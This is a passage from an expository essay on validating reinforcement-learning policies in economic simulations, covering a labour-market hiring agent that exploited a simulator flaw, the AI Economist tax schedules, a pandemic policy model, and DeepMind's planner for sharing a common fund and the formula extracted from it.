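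Most markets fall somewhere between the mining town and the market the theory assumes. In the model, the third term shrinks in proportion to the firm's share of the market. For one of a thousand equal firms, it is under 2% of the cost of a vacancy, and the theory is a good approximation. For one of ten, it is still about 1.8 times that cost. Whether the strategy is an artifact therefore depends partly on the firm's actual market share, which has to come from outside the simulation.

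There is a lot of evidence that employers have some power over wages. The usual measure is the percentage of its workers a firm would lose by cutting its own wage by 1%, which would be unlimited under perfect competition. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, collected 73 studies and found a median of 1.9 and a mean of 3.0. If the supply of workers were its only constraint, a firm with a value of 2 would pay workers two-thirds of what they add to revenue. The shortfall is called a *markdown*.

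Much of this power seems to come from a different source than the agent's. Caldwell and colleagues treat a firm that is the whole market as a special case, and point to evidence that the main source is probably differences between jobs. A nurse who likes her hospital's location and shifts may accept a lower wage even if twenty other hospitals are hiring, so her employer can underpay her without restricting vacancies to loosen the market.

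Roussille and Scuderi (2026), in *Bidding for Talent*, tested rival models of wage-setting on Hired.com, a platform where firms bid for workers, mostly in technology. They could see every offer each candidate received. Their tests rejected perfect competition, but favoured models in which firms ignore strategic interactions with one another over models in which firms compete as a few large players would. The preferred model implies an average markdown of 19.5%, compared with 26.6% in the strategic alternative. This is evidence against the agent's strategy in that market, where a typical candidate has many possible employers.

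The closest real counterpart to the strategy is in *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages* (Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin, 2024). In its model, a worker bargaining with a large employer can't use that employer's other vacancies as an alternative, so size itself lowers wages. Fitted to Austrian data, the model implies that this effect lowers wages by about 2.6%, while the agent's strategy lowered them by more than 10%. Size also seems to matter in the United States, where firms with over 10% of the local wage bill adjust employment and wage bills less than other firms when monetary policy changes (*Monopsony Power and the Transmission of Monetary Policy*). *Determinants of Price Markups at Japanese Firms and Implications for Productivity* (Aoki, Hogen and colleagues) finds that firms in Japan, on which the simulation is based, have raised their wage markdowns.

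A markdown does not prove monopsony, however. *Monopsony and Backloaded Compensation* (Rubens and Silveira, 2026) studied American accounting firms, which underpay junior staff partly to motivate them with the prospect of higher pay later. Monopsony still accounted for a 15% markdown over a whole career. *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages* (Faia, Lochner and Schoefer, 2026) studied Germany, which introduced a minimum wage in 2015. A binding minimum wage should shrink markdowns because it stops firms from paying less, but measured markdowns moved only 0–25% as much as a monopsony model predicted. The markdowns may have reflected something other than monopsony, they may have been badly measured, or the standard monopsony model may be wrong.

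### Measurements that would decide

To decide whether the agent's strategy is an insight about a particular town, an analyst would start with each employer's share of the vacancies that local workers would seriously consider. If no employer has more than about 1%, the strategy won't work. If one employer has half, she would next measure how much wages rise when that employer posts more vacancies, preferably using increases unrelated to local conditions, such as those caused by a large export order.

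Employers can also have the power to use the strategy without using it, a distinction Caldwell and colleagues stress. A merger between two large local employers would be a useful test. If the two were using the agent's strategy, the merged firm should post fewer vacancies than they did separately, even with the same productivity and demand for its products, and wages should fall. The arrival of a big competitor should have the opposite effect. If wages are low but vacancies don't respond to such changes, the employers' power probably comes from something else, such as differences between jobs.

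### What the known answer contributed

Without the theoretical value of 0.78, little in the training results would have looked wrong. The reward had levelled off, and the strategy had an economic explanation backed by decades of research. An analyst could have reported that reinforcement learning had discovered monopsony in a competitive labour market. Retraining in the same simulation would have reproduced the mistake.

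Zhang and Chen learned from the known answer that something was wrong and how far off the agent was. They could find the cause because they also had the profit function as a formula and could differentiate it. When the simulator is a neural network or a large program that models thousands of interacting households, there may be no formula short enough to interpret term by term.

Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. The model's formula for the chance of filling a vacancy gives 0.55 at the theoretical equilibrium but 1.88 at a tightness of 0.1. Zhang and Chen assume that this probability stays between 0 and 1, so a simple range check would have shown that the agent had moved into conditions the formula doesn't describe. An analyst could also add more firms and see whether the strategy persists. In an earlier simulation, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Labor Market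 Simulations* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) found that the strategies agents learned depended on how much competition they faced. But training many agents at once takes a lot of computation and may never converge, because each agent keeps reacting to the others.

Analysts can also build and test a simplified version of their simulator for which theory does give an answer. "The AI Economist" did this by comparing its tax schedules with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Even if the simplified version passes, the full simulator may contain an error that it leaves out. Agreement with theory also doesn't show that the theory is right. Zhang and Chen's corrected agent, for example, would be badly wrong about the mining town.

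Chen's companion paper shows how much harder the judgement is without an exact benchmark. With tightness held fixed during each run, the peak change in employment after a rise in productivity was about 25 times as large in the learning firm's economy as the conventional solution predicted. Chen suggests that this might help explain why unemployment in real economies varies more than standard models predict. The gap could reflect a real feature of how firms learn, but it could also come from the training, since Chen acknowledges that learning agents add noise, or from the conventional solution, which is itself an approximation that replaces the model's curves with straight lines near equilibrium. The comparison can't separate these causes. Solving the same model accurately without the straight-line approximation would at least show how much of the gap the approximation causes.

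## The AI Economist's tax schedule, which its authors could not explain

Zhang and Chen could recognise their agent's hiring strategy as an error because economists had already calculated the right answer, which tax designers rarely have. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), a team based mainly at the software company Salesforce, used reinforcement learning to set income taxes in a simulated economy too complicated for existing tax formulas. They then published an expanded version, also called *The AI Economist*, in the journal *Science Advances* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). In both versions, the learned taxes scored higher than a leading formula, and their pattern of rates differed from every schedule the team compared them with.

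### The simulated economy

Four or ten workers move around a grid that contains wood and stone. They can gather these materials, trade them for coins, or use one unit of each to build a house, which pays between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. Actions such as moving, gathering and building cost effort. Each worker learns by reinforcement learning to maximise its utility

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L$$

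where $C$ is its coins, $L$ is its total effort, and a positive $\eta$ makes an extra coin worth less to a richer worker. Nobody programmed any occupations, but workers with little building skill learned to gather materials and sell them, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year another neural network, the planner, sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points from 0 to 100%. A marginal rate applies only to the part of a worker's income inside that bracket. The brackets copy those of the US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. At the end of the year the simulation collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers. The planner's inputs include trades and incomes but not workers' skill.

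The planner and the workers learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. When taxes change, the workers' best actions change, and their response changes which taxes are best for the planner. Workers who face high taxes before they have learned to earn may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers for 50 million steps without taxes, then gradually raised the maximum rate, and kept the planner's choices very random until the workers had experienced many different schedules.

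The planner had one of two objectives. The first multiplies equality by productivity:

$$\Big(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\Big)\times\sum_i C_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of workers and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. The first factor is 1 if all workers own the same amount and 0 if one of them owns everything. The second objective averages the workers' utilities, giving poorer workers more weight.

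Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with an economy without taxes, with US federal rates for 2018, which rise from 10% to 37%, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

This formula gives the marginal rate $\tau$ at income $z$. $G$ is the weight society puts on an extra coin for people who earn more than $z$. The term $a$ is large where many people earn about $z$ relative to the number who earn more. The *elasticity* $e$ is the percentage by which income rises when workers keep 1% more of each extra coin.

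### The surprise

On the map with four workers, the planner set its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the brackets either side, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510. The US rates rise with income, and Saez's formula gives rates that fall with income in this economy. The planner's schedule follows neither pattern and scored better than both.

| Gain over Saez's formula | 4 workers | 10 workers |
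|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted utility | over 8% | 2% |

The planner also scored highest on four other maps, where water divides ten workers into two groups. On one map, however, its lead over the US rates in equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

These comparisons are fair to Saez's formula. The 2020 preprint reported a gain of 16%, but it applied the formula with an elasticity estimated by regression. For the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues tried a wide range of elasticities and used the one that worked best for the formula. The gains are also averages over five or ten training runs, not results from the luckiest run, so the optimiser's curse in its simple statistical form can't account for much of them. Model exploitation could still account for much of them, because the team trained and scored every schedule in the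 same simulator.

Zheng and colleagues describe how the schedules differ between maps and objectives, and write that it is "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of them because the environments are too complex. They regard the differences as evidence that the method adapts to circumstances.

### What the checks in simulation can establish

Saez's formula is exact for a simple economy in which people choose once how much to work and don't affect one another. Zheng and colleagues built such an economy with 100 workers, and their planner learned almost the same rates as the formula gives and achieved about the same welfare, so a serious fault in the way the planner learns is unlikely. But the simple economy has no map or trade and lasts only one year, so this test couldn't detect mistakes in how the full simulation handles space, trade or multiple years.

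The team also repeated the training with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine a program's starting state and its random events, and measured the distance between the resulting schedules. The median distance was 0.15 between two runs with the same map and objective, and 0.57 between runs with different ones. If the difference is spread evenly over the seven brackets, these figures correspond to about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket. A randomly chosen pair from different settings was further apart than a pair from the same setting 98% of the time.

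The unusual rates are therefore not an accident of one training run. But every run used the same simulator, so an error in it could still explain the rates, like the one Zhang and Chen's agent found. A stronger test would be for a second team to rebuild the simulation from its published description and see whether the same schedule emerges.

The variation between maps is harder to interpret. In the divided world, one side has both wood and stone and the other has only stone. When the two most skilled workers start on the richer side, the planner trained to maximise equality times productivity sets lower tax rates on incomes of 204 to 510 coins than on incomes below 84. When those workers start on the poorer side, it sets higher rates on the 204 to 510 range than on incomes below 84. The training procedure is therefore unlikely to produce the same odd shape in every economy, but this variation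 also means that high rates on middle incomes are not a general finding about taxes. To choose a schedule, a government would have to know which map its country resembles, and nobody has stated which measurable features of an economy call for which schedule.

### A mechanism for part of the schedule

Zheng and colleagues did trace one effect. In the economy with four workers, the two least skilled earn less when the planner raises the tax rate on incomes of 204 to 510 coins, although only the most skilled builder earns enough to pay it. The builder then buys less wood and stone, so the gatherers sell less and at a lower price.

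Tax theory predicts an effect in this direction once it includes the market for materials. Suppose a house pays 22 coins, the materials cost $m$, and the effort of building is worth 6 coins to the builder. The simulation taxes income net of what the worker spends on materials, so at a marginal rate $t$ the house is worth building if

$$(1-t)(22-m)\ge 6,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\le 22-\frac{6}{1-t}$$

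Without a tax, the builder will pay up to 16 coins for the materials. At a 40% tax rate it will pay up to 12, and at 70% only 2. The gatherers therefore bear part of the tax, even though only the builder pays it.

Economists knew of this possibility long before the simulation. In 1982, Joseph Stiglitz showed that if skilled and unskilled workers do different jobs that depend on each other, a government has a reason to tax top earners' last dollar less, because their extra work raises the pay of the unskilled. Saez's formula leaves out this effect because it assumes one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income.

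The effect gives a reason for the low rates between 160 and 510 coins, but not for the high rates below them, which a second standard argument might explain. A marginal rate affects a worker's decision to earn another coin only if that coin falls in the bracket the rate applies to. A builder who already earns 300 coins pays the 39-to-160 rate on 121 of them, whatever it does next. At 60%, this takes about 73 coins but leaves the reward for building one more house unchanged. High rates in the middle brackets and low rates above them could therefore collect a lot from the builder while it keeps buying from the gatherers.

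This explanation is a conjecture, but anyone with the simulator could test it. The drawback of such a schedule is that workers who earn between 39 and 160 coins keep little of each extra coin, so if the conjecture is right, adding more of these workers should lead the planner to lower the rate.

Zheng and colleagues offer the elasticity in Saez's formula as further evidence that interactions matter. They first estimated it much as an economist would, by comparing total income under different flat taxes, and got 0.87. But when they tried a range of values in the formula, welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3. If $G$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 1.5, the formula gives a rate of 38% with the lower elasticity and 15% with the higher one.

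They name interactions between workers as a key cause of this gap. Interactions probably contribute, but an elasticity chosen to maximise welfare compensates for all the formula's faults at once, including its failure to account for workers who shift income from year to year. Repeating both calculations without trade would show how much of the gap comes from it.

### The test with people

The 2020 preprint also describes an experiment with people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. They played in groups of four, each controlling one worker for five minutes at a time, and experienced the four tax systems in random order. Each person received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on the utility they achieved. Pay averaged about $20 an hour.

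For this experiment Zheng and colleagues used a schedule they called the "Camelback", after its shape. Like the main 2022 schedule, it had high rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, whereas the main 2020 schedule had a high rate on incomes above 510. The team chose the Camelback from several learned schedules that had matched or beaten the alternatives in simulation. They didn't retrain it, but they divided all the income brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

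On equality multiplied by productivity, the Camelback did significantly better than no taxes and about as well as the US rates and Saez's formula. On weighted utility it scored 42, while the other three scored between 24 and 37. Salesforce called the performance "surprising and encouraging". The performance counts against the suspicion that such a schedule works only on the simulated workers that trained alongside it.

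However, the team had removed trade from the game because none of the trading interfaces they tried was usable enough. Gatherers had nobody to sell to, so the experiment couldn't test whether taxing the builder lowered gatherers' prices, the one mechanism Zheng and colleagues had identified. Since the Camelback did well anyway, it probably helped poorer players mainly by redistributing money, which fits the conjecture about middle brackets better than the explanation based on prices.

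There are also statistical reasons for some caution. Zheng and colleagues excluded 14 of the 125 games because the players together produced less than 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of technical problems or idle players. But taxes can themselves discourage production, and excluding the least productive games would make a tax that did so look better than it was. The results for the two objectives come from different batches of games, so neither confirms the other. The team also mentions that schedules from planners with more random choices transferred less well to people. If they learned this by trying several schedules on people before choosing the Camelback, its score will be somewhat too high, because choosing the best performer favours schedules that scored well partly by luck.

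### Whether the method escapes the Lucas critique

One advantage Zheng and colleagues list is that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the workers adapt to every change in taxes. It does avoid the mistake in the earlier inflation example, where the model held people's expectations fixed.

The simulated workers learned to exploit the tax schedule by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 60% on income between 39 and 160 coins and 10% on everything else. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 153 coins in tax, while one who earns 320 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 92.5. The planner's schedule still raised the most revenue overall, despite this tax avoidance.

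The simulated people's preferences stay fixed when taxes change, as Lucas recommended, but the researchers chose those preferences themselves. They adjusted the effort costs, the skills and $\eta$ until incomes under the US rates roughly matched the American income distribution of 2018, but that match doesn't establish how people would respond to other taxes.

Suppose two workers both earn 100 coins at a tax rate of 30%. One has an elasticity of 0.25 and the other an elasticity of 1. If the rate rises to 65%, each keeps half as much of an extra coin. The first worker's income falls to 84 coins and the second's to 50. This difference was not visible in their incomes at 30%, but the best tax depends heavily on it.

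The workers are also rational by design, because reinforcement learning trains them to maximise their utility. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable assumption for taxes, because the stakes are high and people face the same decision every year. Their own experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since human players often blocked one another's access to materials, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The absence of trade may explain part of that difference. The simulated workers also cannot hide income or train for a better job, as real taxpayers can.

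The method therefore replaces an assumption that behaviour stays fixed with assumptions about what people want and can do. These may well be better, but they need evidence from outside the simulator. Past changes in the top tax rate would be a useful source. If the price mechanism matters in reality, raising the tax on high earners should lower the earnings of their suppliers, such as builders' merchants and subcontractors, even when the suppliers' own taxes stay the same.

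### A pandemic policy with readable rules

The same group then tried to make its policies easier to explain. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States with a model fitted to data from 2020. Planners for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. chose how strict their restrictions should be, on a scale of ten levels, while a federal planner set direct payments to citizens. In place of a neural network, each state used a log-linear rule:

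$$P(\text{level } j)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(b_j+\sum_k W_{kj}\,o_k\Big)$$

Each $o_k$ is a fact about the state, such as the number of people infected. The weight $W_{kj}$ measures how much that fact influences the choice of level $j$, and $b_j$ is the state's general leaning towards that level. Anyone can read the weights and see what drives the decisions.

Most of the rule's responses made sense: it tightened restrictions as infections rose and loosened them as vaccinations increased. But it also loosened restrictions strongly as time passed, whatever the state of the epidemic. Trott and colleagues point out that the date may be less meaningful than measures of health or the economy, and suggest that a user could limit its influence. The rule probably relied on the date because every simulated pandemic began on 22 March 2020 and vaccines always arrived in January 2021, so the date was a good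 guide to what would happen next. It would be useless in a pandemic with a different timetable. A neural network could have relied on the date just as heavily without anyone noticing.

In the simulation, the learned policies began with stricter restrictions than real governments had imposed and relaxed them sooner. Deaths were considerably lower, but average unemployment was higher. Welfare, which combined health and economic output, rose by 4.7% nationally and improved in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions.

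Trott and colleagues then varied how strongly unemployment and infections respond to restrictions. The national gain remained under most of these changes and disappeared only when the responses were very different from the fitted ones. This is good evidence that moderate errors in those two responses don't produce the gain. The test doesn't cover errors in the model's structure. In every version, infections never cross state lines, nobody catches the disease twice, and people never tire of obeying the rules. On 2021 data that the team hadn't used for fitting, the model accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment but only 35% of the variation in deaths. Trott and colleagues also acknowledge that rational agents may not represent real people well enough, and they don't endorse using the policies.

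Salesforce commissioned an outside review of the risks before it released the pandemic work. According to Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, the reviewers warned that a simulation gives its recommendations "a veneer of precision and objectivity". The company was less careful when it announced the tax paper in 2022. It asked whether humans or AI could design more effective tax policy and answered that "AI does it better", although the paper stated that its results were not ready for real-world use.

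Readable rules can also perform worse. In their 2020 work on taxes, Zheng and colleagues tested planners that used a simple linear rule, which did significantly worse than the US rates, Saez's formula and the neural network. Requiring a readable planner from the start would have meant losing the neural network's gain. The alternative is to train a neural network first, then look for a simple rule that reproduces most of its behaviour.

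## A rule for sharing a common fund, extracted from a neural network and tested on people

A team based mainly at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to divide a shared fund among players of an online game, wrote a one-line formula that imitates it, and tested both on people (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*). The formula matched the network in one experiment and earned players slightly less than an improved network in another, and players preferred the formula.

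### The game

Four players share a fund that starts at its maximum of 200 coins. Each round, a planner offers each player part of the fund. Players choose how much of their offer to return and keep the rest as earnings. The returned coins grow by 40% and go back into the fund. If $R$ is the size of the fund, $e_i$ the offer to player $i$ and $c_i$ the amount that player returns, then

$$R_{\text{next}} = \min\Big(200,\;\; R - \sum_i e_i + 1.4\sum_i c_i\Big)$$

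If the planner offers the whole fund every round, the players can keep 29% of it each time indefinitely, because the other 71% grows back to the original amount. If the fund starts full, they share 57 coins a round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. If they keep half instead, the fund shrinks by 30% a round and they earn only 333 coins in total.

The two obvious ways to divide the fund both have a serious flaw. With equal shares, a player who returns one more coin adds 1.4 coins to the fund but gets only a quarter of that, 0.35 coins, in the next round. Returning nothing and relying on the others pays better. Shares proportional to what each player returned in the previous round remove this temptation, but a player who returns nothing even once gets no offer, so has nothing to return, and is out of the game for good. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap. One formula covers both rules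 and everything between them:

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The returns $c$ are those of the previous round, and $w$ is the weight on equal shares. A $w$ of 1 gives equal shares, and a $w$ of 0 gives proportional ones.

### Training on virtual players

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play, so Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games between people and used them to train *virtual players*, neural networks that imitate how people behaved. Each virtual player predicts what share of the offer a person would return, using a memory of earlier rounds and the information a human player could see: the four offers, the four latest returns and the size of the fund. The researchers then trained the planner, another network with a memory, to maximise the total earnings of groups of four virtual players.

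*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by an overlapping team, describes a paradox in this approach. A planner needs a good model of people to find a good policy, but building one requires data on how people behave under that policy. Models that imitate people can also be inaccurate outside their training data, and an optimiser could exploit those errors.

Koster and colleagues dealt with the paradox by working in stages. People had played 234 of the 537 recorded games under early prototypes of the planner, so the virtual players had learned from games played under policies somewhat like the final one. The choice of virtual players is more questionable. From many saved versions, the team kept four that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little when the fund was split at random. Because virtual players chosen partly for their results may not imitate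 people accurately, it was essential to test the planner on real people.

### The first test on people

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four ways of dividing the fund. A higher Gini index means more inequality.

| | Equal shares | Half and half ($w=0.5$) | Proportional | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which the fund lasted 40 rounds | 5% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
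| Games in which all four players were still active | 5% | 30% | 0% | 55% |
| Gini index of earnings | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | just under 0.4 | just over 0.2 |

Groups under the planner earned about 150% more than groups with proportional shares, which earned the most of the other three. (The wording in the paper leaves open whether the 55% refers to all games or only to those that lasted, but only 55% of all 40 games is a whole number.)

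The fund was hardly more likely to last under the planner than under proportional shares. The planner mainly changed how many people still benefited at the end. The low inequality under the first two rules doesn't count in their favour, because most of those groups emptied the fund early and everyone earned little.

The planner unexpectedly reduced inequality compared with proportional shares, although its objective didn't include equality. Among its games that lasted, those with higher earnings were more equal, whereas with proportional shares the higher-earning games were less equal.

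The virtual players had predicted the results well, including the spread of earnings and inequality across groups. Koster and colleagues discarded roughly 10% of games because a player dropped out, which may have distorted the comparison. If players whom the proportional rule had shut out were more likely to leave, discarding their games would have removed some of that rule's worst results and understated the planner's lead.

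### From the network to a formula

To extract the rule, Koster and colleagues first looked for patterns in the planner's offers. The planner divided the fund more equally when the fund was fuller. It usually withheld offers from players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer.

The link between fuller funds and more equal offers could be misleading, because a fund is likely to be full when everyone is returning a lot, and then even proportional shares are nearly equal. To test whether the size of the fund itself affected the offers, the team gave the planner false readings of it in games with virtual players. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, reports that they multiplied the true figure by factors between 0.1 and 6. When the planner received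 a tenth of the true figure, it divided the fund about as unequally as the proportional rule does. Inflated readings made its offers more equal. The reading itself was therefore affecting the offers. The largest factors are weaker evidence than the small ones, because they often produced readings above 200, which never occurred in training.

The next step was to write down a rule with the same property. Koster and colleagues kept the formula for offers but let the weight on equal shares depend on the fund:

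$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{k}$$

They tried 101 values of $k$, from about 0.007 to 148, on the virtual players. Earnings were highest at $k = 22$, which makes the rule almost purely proportional until the fund is nearly full. The table shows the rule's offers at this value when one player returned nothing in the previous round and the other three returned equal amounts.

| Size of the fund | 150 | 180 | 190 | 200 |
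|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on equal shares, $w$ | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Offer to the player who returned nothing | 0.07 | 4.4 | 15.4 | 50 |
| Offer to each of the others | 50.0 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 50 |

Suppose the fund stands at 150 and the other three players return 80% of what they receive. The fund grows to 168 and then to 187, and over these three rounds the free rider is offered 0.07, 0.9 and 11 coins. Players can return only whole coins, so the free rider cannot contribute until the third round. In general, a player who returned nothing is offered at least one coin only once the fund reaches about 169. Koster and colleagues found in simulation that rules which became generous earlier did worse, because the players they readmitted received too little to participate properly.

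Before trying the rule on people, the team ran it on the virtual players, which had not been trained on it. The simulation predicted that the rule would do about as well as the planner.

### The formula beside the network

In the second experiment, 40 new groups played under each of three conditions: the formula, the planner and proportional shares. As predicted, the formula and the planner both produced higher earnings than proportional shares, with no significant difference between them, and the formula produced the lowest inequality of the three.

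With only 40 groups per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in earnings. Koster and colleagues then trained new virtual players on data from 990 games, including games under the planner and the formula, and used those players to train a new planner. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per condition, the new planner produced significantly higher earnings than the formula, and the formula again produced less inequality. Some of the difference in inequality may reflect the planner's objective, which rewards only total earnings. When the team added a penalty for inequality in simulation, planners, like the formula, produced less inequality but lower earnings.

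Players clearly preferred the formula to the new planner, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were keener to play under it again. But players under the formula were told that everyone would receive coins when the fund was large and that those who returned most would receive more when it was small, whereas players under the planner were told only that it aimed to make them all as much money as possible. They may therefore have preferred the formula partly because it was explained, and knowing what to expect may also have improved its results. Testing the formula with instructions as vague as the planner's would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the formula itself. The distinction might matter less to a government, since one advantage of a simple rule is that it is easy to explain.

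A fourth experiment tested whether experience would undo the gains. According to *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource*, earlier research found that people play repeated games of this kind less sustainably over time. Groups in the fourth experiment played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new planner and fell with proportional shares, even though the instructions for proportional shares now said that everyone could safely keep 29%. Koster and colleagues didn't include the formula in this experiment, so it's unknown whether its results also improve with experience.

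### A planner trained to win votes

Three years earlier, much of the same team had used people's votes rather than their earnings as the objective. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), one "head" player received 10 coins each round and three "tail" players received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. Everyone chose how much to put into a fund, which grew by 60%, and the planner divided all of it before the next round.

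The planner was compared with three rules named after political philosophies. Suppose the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and three tail players with 2 coins each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins.

| Rule | Head player receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
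| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares encouraged free riding, the libertarian rule preserved the initial inequality, and the liberal egalitarian rule gave head players little reason to contribute. The planner trained on virtual players. They voted according to how much each rule had paid them relative to their starting coins, which had best predicted real votes in pilot games. The planner arrived at a variant of the liberal egalitarian rule with an added sanction, under which players who put in less than about half of their coins received almost nothing back.

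New participants then played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted on which to play again for money. The planner's rule won 66.2% of 776 votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% of 740 against the libertarian rule, and 54.5% of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which showed no reliable preference for either rule.

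Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on simulated players that rationally maximised their own returns, as the workers in "The AI Economist" did. This planner paid mostly the tail players, who had three of the four votes. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57.2% of participants preferred the planner trained on imitations of people. The policy of paying mostly the tail players was an artifact of the simulated population. But the two planners did equally well when all four players started with the same number of coins, so the assumption of rationality was harmful only under some conditions.

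The team also tested the planner's rule against human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new participants, 62.4% preferred the planner's rule to the referees' divisions, which depended less on how much each player had contributed.

The team designed the 2022 planner to be readable. They gave it no memory, so its rule depends only on the current round and fits on a chart with two axes, the fraction the head player contributed and the fraction the tail players contributed. The study doesn't show how much, if at all, this restriction hurt the planner's performance. In the later game with the lasting fund, a planner without memory did slightly worse than one with memory.

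Both planners helped players who had fallen behind and penalised free riding. That agreement is encouraging but modest evidence for a general principle, because both studies used similar virtual players and similar online recruits.

### What makes an extracted mechanism checkable

A formula that people can read still needs a *mechanism*, a causal explanation of how it is supposed to work, stated in variables that someone can measure outside the model. For the common fund, the mechanism is roughly as follows. While the fund is low, free riders receive almost nothing, so the fund rebuilds from the coins of players who return a lot. Once it is nearly full, everyone receives enough to take part again, and the readmitted players return more than before.

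Every quantity in that chain has to be measurable without the simulator. This was easy in the game because the screen showed the fund and each player's returns. The manager of a fishery has to estimate the stock and may not know how many fish the water can support. The exponent of 22 makes the formula very sensitive to such errors. If the manager underestimates the stock by 5%, a full fund of 200 looks like 190, and the weight on equal shares drops from 1 to 0.32. If the manager believes the maximum is 220 when it is really 200, the weight never rises above 0.12. To use the rule outside the game, an analyst would have to find a less steep version or show that the measurements are accurate enough for this one.

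The chain should also predict what happens along the way. If the fund recovered but readmitted players again returned nothing, the explanation would be wrong even if total earnings were high. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) shows how useful such intermediate measurements can be. Its planner recommended which players in a network of 16 should connect. By the last round, 77.7% of players were cooperating, compared with 42.8% when the network never changed and 61.2% under a hand-written rule that separated cooperators from free riders.

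Under this planner, free riders on average never earned less than cooperators. This counts against the usual explanation for cooperation in changing networks, which is that people stop free riding because they lose out when others cut them off. The planner instead moved free riders into small groups made up almost entirely of cooperators, which suggests that the free riders responded to their neighbours' example.

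Finally, the analyst should say in advance when the mechanism will fail. The formula for the common fund implies at least one such case, a fund that starts badly depleted and recovers slowly. Below 169 coins, or about 85% of the maximum, the formula is almost identical to proportional sharing, so in this case it should produce the same poverty traps. An experiment that starts the fund at 60 coins with slower growth could test this.

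A follow-up study states more explicitly when its rules apply. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, trained a planner for many overlapping funds and extracted two rules from it. One depends on resources and is meant for networks where everyone has a similar number of connections. The other depends on how well connected each fund's owner is and is meant for networks with a few large hubs. Anyone can tell which rule applies by counting connections. But Oin and colleagues tested the rules only on simulated individuals whose strategies follow a fixed formula, so they have not yet shown that either rule works on people.

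Researchers can also test whether people can follow a rule. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, point out that there is no agreed measure of how readable a policy is. Researchers broadly agree, though, that someone who understands a policy should be able to predict what it will do in a given situation. *ReShap* (2026) describes such a test, in which participants see a situation from an Atari video game together with a readable policy and must infer the next action. Koster and colleagues asked players only whether the formula was easy to understand. Players who agreed that it was might still have been surprised by how much less a free rider receives at 180 coins than at 200, because the instructions contained no numbers.

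### Whether the rule is a story fitted afterwards

A sceptic can object that the formula only rationalises the policy after the fact. Anyone who studies a complicated network for long enough will find a pattern in it, and people are good at inventing reasons for patterns. Koster and colleagues compare their planner to a forgiving strategy from game theory and to a theory about how nations become more equal as they develop. These comparisons make the policy feel familiar, but they aren't evidence that it works for the suggested reason. Explanations can also be wrong, as when Zhang and Chen's introduction described their agent as hiring too many workers when it was hiring too few.

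The objection weakens the claim that the formula explains the network much more than the claim that the formula works. When people played under the formula, it beat proportional sharing, and that result would hold even if the network had been doing something else entirely. A government could therefore adopt the formula without using the network.

The formula doesn't fully describe the network. The experiment with false readings shows that the network used the size of the fund, but the preprint also reports that the network sometimes shut out players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the formula doesn't do. The network's offers also tended to anticipate what players would return, while the formula uses what they returned last time. One or more of these differences may explain the extra earnings under the new planner.

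The evidence for a sharing rule has to come from how people behave, because no program can grade it the way one could grade the chess concepts taken from AlphaZero. Three kinds of test can address a sceptic's doubts, and the study partly carries out each of them.

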